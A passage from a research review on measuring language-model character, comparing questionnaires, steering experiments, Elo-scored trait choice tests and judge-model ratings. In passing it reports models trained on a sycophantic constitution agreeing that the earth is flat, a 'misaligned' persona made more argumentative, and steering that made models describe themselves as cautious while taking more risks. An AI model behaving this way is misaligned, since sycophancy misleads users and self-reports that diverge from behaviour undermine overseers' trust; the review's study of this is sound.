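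The null behavioural results should be read with caution for two reasons. First, Han and colleagues chose the sycophancy and risk-taking tasks because they had shown the most counterintuitive patterns in the earlier analysis, so they were testing where a failure was most likely. Second, giving in on a moral dilemma is a doubtful sign of being supportive and compassionate. To tell whether the prompts had no effect or the tasks are unresponsive, researchers need an intervention that does change behaviour on them.

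### Steering one model on both measures

A year later, several of the same researchers found one. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction, such as a persona vector, to a model's activations while it produces an answer. This let them apply the same direction, at a matched strength, while a model filled in a questionnaire and while it performed a task.

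They tested one trait, willingness to take risks, in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3). One behavioural task was again the card task. The other was the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a balloon earns money, but the player loses the money if the balloon bursts, which it does at an unknown point. The model states in advance how many times it would pump.

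For self-report, they combined the Big Five scores into a profile typical of human risk-takers, who tend to be high in extraversion and openness and low in the other three traits. They also used DOSPERT, a questionnaire on which respondents rate how likely they are to do thirty risky things, such as betting a day's income on horses.

The team had nine methods of building a direction, which fall into four families by the material they contrast:

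- Task instructions (two methods): orders such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", against orders to be cautious
- Own choices (two methods): the model's activations on rounds where it tends to turn over many cards, against those where it tends to turn over few, with no written description of risk
- Risk descriptions (three methods): a person who, for example, "seeks thrills and adventure", against a cautious one
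- Big Five profiles (two methods): an open, outgoing and careless person against the opposite, with no mention of risk

Steering a model's activations in any direction can change its answers, so Kocielnik and colleagues also steered each model with eight random directions. They measured a direction's effect as the difference between adding it and subtracting it. They counted an effect only if it had the intended sign and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, with both the mean and the standard deviation taken from the random directions.

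| Source of the direction | Behavioural tests beyond the control | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Each test applies one method to one model on one task. The two families of directions that describe a person failed all 40 behavioural tests but passed 31 of the 40 corresponding questionnaire tests. Under these directions, models usually described themselves as bigger risk-takers but then turned over about as many cards as before. Directions from the model's own choices had by far the largest effects on behaviour, but their typical effect on self-report was no larger than a random direction could produce.

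The own-choice directions did change behaviour on these tasks, so the zeros can't be explained by the tasks being insensitive. But this does not show that the tasks respond to a general appetite for risk. A model presumably turns over more cards when few of them are losers, so a direction that separates its bold rounds from its timid ones might represent how favourable the cards look. The directions were also very specific to the task they came from. On the other task, they had only 7% of the effect of a direction built for that task.

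### Whether the steering was too weak

The average effect of the trait descriptions on behaviour stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 units even when the researchers raised the strength in steps to eight times the original. A few individual combinations crossed the threshold at higher strengths, but not always with the intended effect. Some directions that should have made Qwen bolder made it more cautious with cards.

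Kocielnik and colleagues also used the same texts as ordinary system prompts, which typically moved the models about eleven times as far as steering did. To compare the two outcomes, they computed a behavioural share,

share = b / (|b| + |s|),

where b is the effect on behaviour and s the effect on self-report. A share of 0.5 means that both moved equally far. The median was 0.51 for task instructions and 0.15 for descriptions of a person, so the descriptions moved behaviour less than a fifth as far as self-report.

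However, none of these shares was negative, so the prompts always moved behaviour in the intended direction, if only slightly. The share reached 0.44 for OLMo with a Big Five profile. Trait descriptions therefore seem to have a small effect on behaviour rather than none, though it is too small to detect when they are applied through steering.

### Risk or large numbers

Task instructions appeared to change both self-description and behaviour, passing 24 of 32 questionnaire tests and 11 of 16 behavioural tests. But telling a model to flip as many cards as possible also tells it to answer with a large number, so these results may not show that the instructions change a disposition underlying both.

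To check for such shortcuts, the researchers built twelve more directions from surface features of the texts, tasks and questionnaires. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. Neither sentence uses risk vocabulary, but this direction shifted results on the card task about one and a half times as far as the direction from the explicit command to take risks.

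They then removed the surface features from each steering direction v by projection:

v′ = v − Σ (v · q) q,

where the q are unit-length directions, at right angles to one another, that together span the surface features. Each term subtracts the part of v that lies along one q, so v′ has nothing in common with any of them. Steering with v′ shows how much of the effect survives.

For task instructions, only 32% of the behavioural effect remained (95% interval 18% to 47%), or 14% with another way of averaging. The remaining effect did not exceed the random control at any strength. Own-choice directions kept 74% of their behavioural effect. The loss for task instructions came mainly from the directions about quantity. Removing a direction for card vocabulary, with the number of cards held fixed, caused no loss.

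The projection may remove too much, because taking a risk in this task means turning over more cards. Even so, after the projection there is little evidence that any of the nine methods affected a single disposition underlying both outcomes.

Questionnaires can also share wording with the intervention being tested. The phrases used for one of the Big Five profiles, such as "outgoing, energetic, sociable", overlap heavily with the items of the Big Five Inventory, so higher scores are unsurprising. The same overlap could easily occur in character training, because anyone writing a questionnaire for a persona would probably draw on its constitution. After the introspection stage, the model would be rating sentences much like those it had learned to write about itself.

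### Moving the two outcomes in opposite directions

Kocielnik and colleagues also mixed a direction that moves behaviour, B, with one that moves self-report, S:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS,

rescaled to unit length, with β between 0.3 and 0.7 and s equal to +1 or −1. If one disposition controlled both outcomes, B and S would be the same direction. Setting s to −1 would then weaken or reverse the mixture, but the two outcomes would still rise and fall together.

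In the experiment, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in about 91% of cases when s was +1. When s was −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69% to 89% depending on the model). In about half of these opposite-direction cases, the model described itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

These figures exclude two models' DOSPERT results, because the self-report directions did not raise the questionnaire score in those cases. Including them lowers the 77% to about 70%. The contrast was harder to produce in Ministral than in the other models, mainly where the behaviour direction by itself moved self-report the same way.

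### Two errors from a questionnaire-only ablation

Suppose a researcher treats each kind of steering as an arm of an ablation, with the unsteered model as the baseline, and scores the arms only by questionnaire. The arm with trait descriptions would produce a false positive. The researcher would report that this component makes the model a risk-taker and would keep it, although the model acts almost exactly as before.

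The arm built from the model's own choices would look like a failure, since its questionnaire scores barely differ from the baseline. Because of this false negative, the researcher would drop the component with the largest effect on behaviour. With one of the mixed directions, the questionnaire could even show greater caution in an arm that takes more risks.

Repeating the questionnaire would not correct either error. Kocielnik and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible answers directly from the model instead of sampling its replies, so repeating it would give the same scores.

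In Open Character Training, the introspection stage seems more likely to produce a false positive, and the distillation stage a false negative. Researchers who score an ablation by questionnaire might therefore attribute a change in character to the introspection stage when it came mostly from distillation.

### From steering to training

This remains a hypothesis, because neither steering nor prompting is training. Fine-tuning may link self-description and behaviour in ways that a single added direction or a prompt cannot.

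There is some evidence that training on behaviour changes self-report. Kocielnik and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, so a questionnaire would have detected that intervention. Steering from the model's own choices, however, did not change self-report. The fine-tuning result does not show whether training on self-descriptions changes behaviour, which matters more for the introspection stage.

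Han and colleagues compared six base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models that were further trained as assistants. The assistants described themselves as more open and less neurotic, and most of their trait scores varied less between runs. But the team gave the behavioural tasks only to the assistants, so the comparison doesn't show whether behaviour also changed.

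A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on first-person descriptions of a trait and another on the same amount of replies that show the trait without naming it. Scoring both copies on self-report and behaviour would show whether either kind of training produces the errors seen with steering.

Risk-taking may also be an unusually difficult trait. Kocielnik and colleagues chose it partly because earlier attempts to link models' self-reports to their behaviour had failed most consistently for that trait. Even in people, they note, risk questionnaires agree with one another but correlate only weakly with behavioural tasks. A style of speech such as sarcasm appears in almost any reply, so self-description and behaviour may diverge less easily for the mostly stylistic personas in Open Character Training.

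### Why simulated users gave a different result

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* found much better agreement between self-report and behaviour. Four models played 75 well-known people and fictional characters. Each simulated persona rated itself on 18 items, chose between fixed options in 30 everyday situations and answered 18 open questions about its conduct. A judge model scored the open answers. All three measures covered the same six facets of personality, including respectfulness and assertiveness.

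Different measures of the same facet had a mean correlation of .73, and 68% of 360 tests met all three requirements the researchers took from Campbell and Fiske. With personas drawn from real users' chats, the mean correlations were .69 and .61 in the two datasets, and 75% and 63% of tests met all three requirements. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met the requirements in every test, but creative imagination could rarely be distinguished from the other facets within a single measure.

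The agreement is probably better partly because the personas differ so much, which raises correlations just as it raises reliability. Suppose self-report and behaviour each reflect a shared disposition plus an unrelated component with a variance of 1. If the disposition has a variance of 2.7 across 75 assorted characters, the correlation is 2.7/3.7, or .73. Among versions of one character, the variance might be only 0.1, and the correlation would then be 0.1/1.1, or .09.

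The models also had a description of the persona in context for every measure, so the same text could inform both their self-ratings and their choices. Self-report and behaviour agreed most when that text stated the persona's traits outright. Within a persona, the correlation between self-report and the behavioural measures was then .89 to .93, depending on the model, compared with .65 to .78 when the model had only a transcript of the persona's words.

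A shared description can't be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues' models had one too. But their behavioural tasks were much less like the questionnaire. A situation with options that run from unassertive to assertive is nearly a questionnaire item, and the persona recounted its behaviour in answering the open questions, so the judge was rating another kind of self-description. This similarity is probably not sufficient either, because Contreras's scenario items also offered fixed options, and without a persona to play, the models' scores on them were unrelated to their direct self-ratings.

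Part of the agreement may come from the models rather than the personas. The same model produces all three sets of scores for a persona, and it may apply its own version of the character consistently. Behavioural measures based only on a transcript correlated .47 to .55 with personality ratings from an online community, noticeably less than with the model's own self-report. Noise in those ratings would lower the correlations in any case, but according to the paper, a shared response style cannot be ruled out.

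The arms of a character-training ablation are usually much more alike than these personas, and they answer without a persona description. The agreement among simulated users suggests that a questionnaire could distinguish a loving model from a sarcastic one, but it is much weaker evidence that a questionnaire could distinguish two arms trained on the same constitution.

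## Trait choices scored as Elo ratings in Open Character Training

Maiya and colleagues devised the trait choice test mainly because models' self-descriptions match their behaviour poorly. They cited Han and colleagues' results and an earlier study in which chatbots' self-reports correlated only weakly with how people perceived them. They also wanted a measure that covers the whole character, including traits the constitution never mentions, and that can distinguish similar personas such as flourishing and loving. Their test adapts earlier studies of values, in which researchers inferred a model's priorities from its choices.

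### A single contest

In each contest, the system prompt gives the model two traits picked at random from the list of 144 single-word traits, such as "blunt", "nostalgic" and "supportive". The model adopts one without saying which and answers a request from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. The judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, infers the chosen trait from the reply, and that trait wins the contest.

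Maiya and colleagues computed the scores from 25,000 of these judgments. The 144 traits form 10,296 possible pairs, so each pair appears in two or three judgments on average, and each trait appears in about 350.

Open Character Training repeated the test with three wordings to check that the results were stable. The model had to choose the trait it "would most like to adopt", the one that "feels most like you", or one at random. The random wording also works as a control. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would pick each trait half the time, and all 144 scores would stay close together. Any clear ranking under this wording must come from something other than a deliberate preference, such as the model's habitual manner or the judge's biases.

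Checking several wordings is sensible, because small changes in a question can alter a model's choices. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found strong and reproducible preferences, but the way models were asked to choose affected which features of the options mattered. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that translating 18 dilemmas into English shifted eight models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average, but the two Claude models being compared stayed in the same order. The comparison in an ablation may therefore still hold if both arms get the same wording.

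### Elo scores and the Bradley–Terry model

If traits A and B have Elo scores R_A and R_B, the expected share of contests that A wins is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each contest, A's score changes according to the result:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A).

S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K is a constant that sets the step size. Suppose "gentle" has a score of 1100, "blunt" has 1000 and K is 32. The expected share for "gentle" is 0.64, so it gains 11.5 points if it wins and loses 20.5 if it loses. "Blunt" loses or gains the same number of points.

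The Bradley–Terry model makes the same assumption about probabilities. In its usual form, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) set out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, each item has a utility u, and

P(A beats B) = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B)).

Multiplying the utilities by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them to Elo points. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of which tasks models choose to do, reports its Bradley–Terry results this way.

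The two methods estimate the scores differently. Elo updating processes the contests one at a time, and Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* presents it as a method for data that arrive in a stream. A Bradley–Terry fit usually uses all the contests at once to find the utilities that make the observed results most probable, so the order of the contests has no effect.

Elo updating gives more weight to recent contests, which only adds noise here because the model doesn't change during the test, whereas chess players improve and decline. With K at 32, a contest fifty rounds back counts about a tenth as much as the latest one, and the score of an evenly matched trait fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 53 points. A Bradley–Terry fit to 350 contests per trait would have a random error of about 19 points. Researchers who prefer Elo updating can reduce the difference by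 using a smaller K or averaging the scores over many shuffled orders.

A Bradley–Terry fit can also include a term for the position of each option. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that several models strongly favoured one position, and removed this effect from its scores. The Center for AI Safety runs every pair in both orders for its public dashboard of model preferences. Maiya and colleagues' random pairing should balance the positions on average, but *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* points out that balancing can make a model that always picks the same position look indifferent. On questions of taste, Claude Opus's average preference was close to zero, and the researchers could not tell whether it had no preference or always picked the same position.

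### What changed after character training

Before training, the three models tended to choose different traits. Qwen 2.5 7B favored "methodical" and "formal", while Llama 3.1 8B more often chose "colloquial". Gemma 3 4B leaned towards "excitable" and "enthusiastic", and its highest-scoring trait under the first wording was "anxious".

Training on the loving constitution spread the scores much more widely in all three models. It also made the models' trait rankings more alike. The average rank correlation between models, which compares only the order of the traits, rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the assistant became more "opinionated" and that different models converged on the same persona.

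Individual traits mostly changed as one would expect. Both the loving and flourishing constitutions lowered traits such as arrogance. The flourishing models moved more towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving models became more contemplative and gentle. The misaligned constitution had roughly the opposite effect, making models more argumentative and less remorseful. The paper's charts show the five largest gains and losses for each persona. Because these were picked from 144 traits for their size, they will partly reflect chance.

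These scores compare each original model with its fully trained version, so they measure the effect of the whole pipeline. The team used a persona classifier and judgments of coherence to find out what the introspection stage added. An ablation could also apply the trait choice test to the distillation-only arm. With a Bradley–Terry fit and 25,000 contests per arm, the difference between two arms on one trait would have a random error of about 26 points. A researcher who cares mainly about "gentle" could make that error much smaller by including the word in every contest.

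### Wider scores and more consistent choices

The scores could spread out without any change in what the model prefers. Suppose a fraction α of contests is in effect a coin toss, perhaps because the model simply takes the first option or because the judge has to guess. Then

P(A wins) = α/2 + (1 − α) × E_A.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) includes this term in its model because language models often decline to choose or say that they are picking at random.

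A judge's mistakes have the same effect. If "gentle" is 200 points ahead of "blunt", the model chooses it in 76% of their contests. If the judge misreads 10% of the replies, whichever trait the model chose, the recorded share is

0.9 × 0.760 + 0.1 × 0.240 = 0.708,

which corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.708/0.292), or 154 points. This is the case α = 0.2, since a coin toss is wrong half the time. Larger gaps shrink by a larger proportion:

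| True gap | Share of contests won | Gap with 10% misread | Gap with 25% misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 79 | 49 |
| 200 | 76% | 154 | 92 |
| 400 | 91% | 272 | 151 |
| 800 | 99% | 367 | 186 |

With a 10% error rate, no gap can appear larger than 382 points, so the measured gap would barely change if an already strong preference became stronger. An error rate that changes with training is a more serious problem. If the judge misreads 25% of the original model's replies and 10% of the trained model's, an unchanged preference of 200 points appears to grow from 92 to 154. This could easily happen, because small models may express a chosen trait faintly before character training and much more clearly afterwards. The same training may also make them less likely to choose whichever option comes first.

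Researchers could measure the judge's error rate by assigning the trait instead of offering a choice. If they tell each arm to be "gentle" and then ask the judge whether the reply is gentle or blunt, they know the right answer. Swapping the order of the two words would show whether the judge tends to pick the first option, which this check alone would not detect.

Noise could also explain part of the higher correlation between models, since noise lowers correlations, but less so when scores are more spread out. To explain the whole rise, though, noise would have to make up about half of the variance in the original models' scores, because 0.44 is about half of 0.87. That seems unlikely with 350 contests per trait, unless the original scores barely differed. At least some of the convergence is probably real, since training three models on one teacher's answers should make them more alike.

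### Traits that fall because others rise

Every Elo update subtracts as many points from the loser as it adds to the winner, so the average of the 144 scores never changes. If ten traits gain 200 points each, the other 134 must lose about 15 points on average, even if the model would show them as readily as before. A Bradley–Terry fit has the same limitation. As Fang and colleagues explain, adding a constant to every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine an absolute level.

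This affects one of Maiya and colleagues' main conclusions. They observe that training suppressed traits opposed to the persona in every case, even though the constitutions focus on desired behaviour, and they argue from this that the model learned the spirit of the constitution and not just its letter.

Elo arithmetic alone would spread the losses thinly over all the other traits, so it does not explain why the largest losses were concentrated in natural opposites such as arrogance. Even so, a large fall only shows that the model now chooses "arrogant" less often when offered another trait. It does not measure how arrogant the model's ordinary replies are, and the replies before training may have contained no arrogance to suppress.

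The claim about the spirit of the constitution is also weaker than it looks, because some of the constitutions mention what to avoid. The loving one includes "avoiding harshness or judgment", and the misaligned one states that the assistant discourages empathy and compassion. The distillation stage also trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own, which directly discourages its previous manner.

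### Whether the preferences are revealed

Economists call a preference revealed when they infer it from what people do, such as what they buy, and stated when people report it. *AI Revealed Preferences* calls its results revealed preferences because the model must carry out the task it picks. The trait choice test meets this standard, since the model must write a reply in the manner it chose.

But the model also reads the names of both traits before it chooses. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how stated and revealed preferences differ, treats a choice between two named values as a stated preference, and counts a preference as revealed when the model picks an action in a dilemma and the researchers work out which values the action supports. By this classification, the trait choice test is somewhere in between, because the model chooses between two named traits and then acts on the choice.

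This matters most for the introspection stage. The loving constitution uses "gently" four times, and the model's reflections about itself tend to restate its constitution. A model that has learned to describe itself as gentle might pick "gentle" from a menu for that reason, especially when the prompt asks which trait feels most like it. The test would then measure the same change in self-description that makes questionnaires hard to interpret, although the model would at least have to write a gentle reply.

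The test can also record a preference when the model has made no choice. Suppose a model ignores the instruction and answers every request in its usual orderly style. When it is offered "structured" and "mystical", it writes a numbered list, and the judge reasonably infers "structured". After thousands of such contests, "structured", "systematic" and "methodical" would have high scores. Someone who wants to know how an assistant normally behaves may even find such scores more useful, but it would be wrong to call them preferences. A score that mixes default manner with deliberate choice is also hard to interpret when only one of them changes.

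### The same model as teacher and judge

GLM 4.5 Air judged these contests and was also the teacher in the distillation stage. A student trained to be gentle learns GLM's version of gentleness, which GLM may recognise more easily than another model or a person would. Fewer misread replies would widen the spread of scores, and a style learned from the same teacher would make the three students look more alike. Using GLM as both teacher and judge could therefore exaggerate both of the paper's main results from this test.

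GLM's judging is probably not the only reason the trained models rank traits similarly. GLM also judged the models before training, when the correlation between their rankings averaged only 0.44, so its general leanings do not produce the same ranking for every model. It is unclear how much better GLM is at judging models it has taught. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "bias and circularity" from using models to evaluate models, and recommend human raters and replication with other judges.

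One independent replication used a different judge. In the blog post *Does model size matter?*, Moehlert trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on the sycophantic constitution, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The standard deviation of the trait scores rose by 14.3% in the smaller model and 5.8% in the larger one, a modest change in the same direction as the original result. The comparison with the paper is loose because the persona was different and the judge was also the starting point for one of the trained models.

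The replication used only 2,000 contests per model, or about 28 per trait, which makes one of its conclusions doubtful. The trained 70B model's ranking correlated 0.70 with the original's, compared with 0.42 for the 8B model, and Moehlert concluded that the larger model had mostly kept its character. But with so few contests, the random error in each score is at least 66 points. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, two runs of the same model would correlate only about 0.70. Testing the original model twice would have shown how much of the change in ranking was noise.

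The trained 8B model clearly became sycophantic, and in sample replies it agreed with users that the earth is flat. In the trait test, however, the most noticeable increases were in "harmonious", "mystical" and "poetic", while "systematic", "analytical" and "logical" fell. Moehlert interprets this as a coherent shift from critical thinking to agreeable language, but it could equally be a change in style. Someone who saw only those trait words would not guess that the model had started to endorse false claims.

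### Nine frontier models

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) applied the test to nine models from different developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model was in 10,256 contests over the same 144 traits. GLM 4.5 Air was again the judge, and the study excluded GLM chat models because judges tend to favour text from their own model family. Excluding them would not help in Open Character Training, because every student model there has learned from GLM.

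The rankings were similar across developers. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.763 over the 36 pairs and ranged from 0.636 for Qwen 3 and Trinity to 0.906 for Claude and GPT-5.1. Traits such as "systematic", "methodical" and "analytical" ranked high for all the models, and "foolish" and "sycophantic" were always in the bottom fifteen. Krishna and colleagues interpret this as a tacit consensus among developers about how an assistant should behave.

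Models that share neither a teacher nor a constitution can reach 0.763, so the 0.87 among the loving models in Open Character Training is high but not extraordinary. Part of the agreement among the nine may come from a shared judge. Replies in a default style may also contribute, since they would raise the same orderly traits for every model.

Krishna and colleagues found that models disagreed most about traits in the middle of the ranking, such as "poetic" and "playful", and suggest that these traits make up a model's distinct personality. Some of this pattern would appear even without real differences between models. Scores are usually close together in the middle, so a small random error moves a trait past many others, while a trait at the very top can only move down.

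The team also found that models with narrower score distributions had higher average scores for creative traits (a correlation of 0.87), and concluded that these models are more creative. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because creative traits scored below assistant-like traits in every model, and even the most creative models only approached the neutral score of 1000. Anything that compresses the scores, including a judge that misreads more replies, brings low scores closer to 1000. For example, GPT-5.1's average for creative traits was 757, and halving the spread of its scores would raise that average to about 879 without changing the order of any pair.

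The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is the most relevant to an ablation, because the two probably share a base model and differ in their later training. Their trait rankings had a correlation of 0.831, but "patient" rose from 79th place to 17th and "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th. These shifts are consistent with users' complaints that GPT-4o's successors were colder and more mechanical, which suggests that the test can detect a character change within a model family, at least when the change is large enough for the public to notice. However, nobody predicted the individual shifts beforehand, and with 144 traits it is easy to find some that fit the complaints.

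### Several orderings in one model

An Elo score or a Bradley–Terry utility assumes that a model has a single ranking of the traits, with noise added. Fang and colleagues point out that this is a strong assumption. With 144 traits there are 10,296 pairwise probabilities, and either method describes them all with 143 free numbers. The assumption also rules out cycles, in which a model prefers trait A to B, B to C, and C to A.

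Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption with seven open models. The models compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the more populous city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings. If the choices come from a single ranking, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even within a single wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

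Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings. In each contest the model draws ranking k with probability π_k and chooses according to that ranking's scores:

P(A beats B) = Σ π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × σ(θ_Ak − θ_Bk)].

Here θ_Ak is the score of A in ranking k, and σ is the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. On the moral dilemmas, six of the seven models needed more than one ranking, with effective numbers of rankings from 1.9 to 4.9. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking.

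The evidence is less clear for a test of character. The gains in prediction were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes, which are probably the closest of the four to a choice of style. Several rankings also appeared for questions of fact, where they reflect persistent mistakes about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among American cities in some rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues add that noise correlated across items could produce the same pattern, and that nobody has yet checked the inferred rankings against other evidence, such as the models' reasoning.

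Trait choices may also follow several rankings because the user's request varies from contest to contest. A sensible assistant might be precise about a spreadsheet and gentle about a bereavement. Suppose half the requests are technical and half emotional, and the model picks "precise" over "gentle" in 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, so the two traits have equal pooled scores. Now suppose training raises the share for "gentle" on emotional requests from 80% to 95% and changes nothing else. The gap on those requests grows by 271 Elo points, but the pooled scores move apart by only 53. Separate scores for different kinds of request would be better for the loving persona, where the behaviour of interest is mostly a response to distress.

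### Trait choices and unprompted behaviour

Users don't ask a character-trained assistant to choose between two traits, so the test is useful for an ablation only if the model's choices predict how it writes when it isn't offered a pair. No published study seems to compare the 144 trait scores with independent ratings of ordinary replies. Research on related kinds of choice gives mixed results.

The most encouraging result comes from *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, which fitted Bradley–Terry rankings to models' choices in scenarios where two values conflict. The rankings predicted held-out choices with accuracy from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then used Petri, a tool in which one model probes another over several turns of conversation, to see how models traded off the same values in a less artificial setting. The results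 agreed well with the rankings for most models, although the test covered only a small set of value pairs. *A List of Research Directions in Character Training* proposes applying the same approach to character-trained models and checking whether the measured values match the constitution.

Other studies found that choices change with the setting. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2026), which helped inspire the trait choice test, compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended conversations. In the conversations, models shifted from protective values such as harmlessness towards personal ones such as the user's autonomy. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment. The estimates were higher from one-off choices designed to elicit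 preferences than from play in strategic games.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a stricter experiment in which seven models chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which the winner's sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred a model's work for a high-ranked outcome to its work for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tasks could register a difference, because work written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

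This is good evidence that a coherent ranking need not motivate a model, but the trait choice test isn't meant to measure motivation. A model could consistently choose "gentle" and write gently when the occasion arises without working harder in order to be gentle. The finding also doesn't hold in every case. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but didn't reliably predict their performance on tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

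Researchers could test the trait scores directly with little work. They could take each arm's replies to the same WildChat requests, with no system prompt, and have a judge from a different model family decide which of two traits each reply shows more clearly. This would produce a second set of scores for the same 144 words without showing the trained model the words or asking it to choose between them. If the difference between the arms were similar in both sets, the trait choices would be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves with users. If the difference appeared only when the model had seen the words, the training would have changed which labels the model picks more than how it normally writes.

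## Judge models that rate how strongly an answer shows a trait

A judge model can score a character-trained model's ordinary replies to users, so the trait words never need to appear in the tested model's prompts. This is closer to what users experience than a questionnaire or a trait choice test, and it costs little enough to repeat for every arm of an ablation. But the judge's own biases affect the score.

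### From replies to an average

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used a typical version of the procedure in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. To find out how early in training a model forms usable persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), they measured how much each vector changed the model's text. They prepared 20 neutral prompts that set up everyday situations, such as a character having to give career advice, without mentioning the trait. The model continued each prompt ten times, with some randomness. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each of the 200 continuations from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present), or reported a refusal. Coherence was scored in a separate request, which helps show whether a vector has merely garbled the text. Each vector's effect was the average trait score with the vector minus the average without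 it.

An ablation follows the same steps, with two trained arms in place of the two conditions. If the trait is gentleness, the rubric (the scoring instructions for the judge) might read:

*Rate how gentle the reply is, from 0 to 100. Ignore its length and accuracy.*

- *0: harsh or dismissive*
- *25: polite but impersonal*
- *50: a stock phrase of sympathy, then an impersonal answer*
- *75: sympathy that fits this person's situation*
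- *100: as for 75, and the advice also takes the person's feelings into account*

Suppose a user has failed a driving test for the third time and asks when they can rebook. One arm's answer is, "You can rebook for ten working days from now. Practise whatever the examiner marked you down for." This is polite but impersonal, so it scores 25. The other arm's answer is, "A third fail is disheartening, and it would be fine to take a break. The earliest new date is ten working days away, but you can pick a later one if you'd rather have more time." This should score about 90.

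A reply that opens with "Oh no, I'm so sorry!" and ends with "You've got this!" is harder to score. It should score 50 under the rubric, but a judge that equates gentleness with enthusiasm might give it 80. If one in six replies from one arm had this form and none from the other did, that 30-point disagreement would shift the difference between the arms' mean scores by five points.

Random variation matters too. Suppose that an arm's replies to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the true difference between the arms varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 8. With 20 prompts and ten replies to each, the standard error of the difference is

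√((2 × 15²/10 + 8²)/20) ≈ 2.3 points.

Ten times as many replies per prompt would reduce this only to about 1.9, while four times as many prompts would reduce it to about 1.2. Adding prompts is therefore the better way to detect a small difference.

The average also doesn't show how the scores are distributed. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, one set of steered continuations had an average evil score of 47.8 and a standard deviation of 48.8. The largest possible standard deviation with that average is about 50, which occurs only when every score is 0 or 100, so the judge was in effect answering yes or no. Another set had an average of 10.4 and a standard deviation of 30.0, which means the judge rated roughly one continuation in ten as thoroughly evil, rather than all of them as slightly evil. In an ablation, a five-point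 difference in the average could likewise come from large changes in a few replies or a slight change in all of them, and these are different effects on character.

Some researchers get a finer scale by using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answer. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, took the judge's probability for each whole number from 0 to 100 and computed the expected value. If the judge gives 60 and 80 a probability of 50% each, the score is 70. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses a similar weighted score. Weighting by probability removes the randomness of sampling from the judge, but not the judge's biases.

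### Tasks on which judges agree with people

Judges do well when the question is clear. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on eight yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a reply promotes illegal behaviour or whether a statement is true according to a reference. GPT-4o with a prompt to reason step by step did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds, and 1 is perfect.) For each of the twelve models that passed the early rounds, verdicts agreed at least 95.5% of the time over five runs at the least random setting. However, one person labelled all 534 items, so the study can't compare the judges' errors with ordinary disagreement between people.

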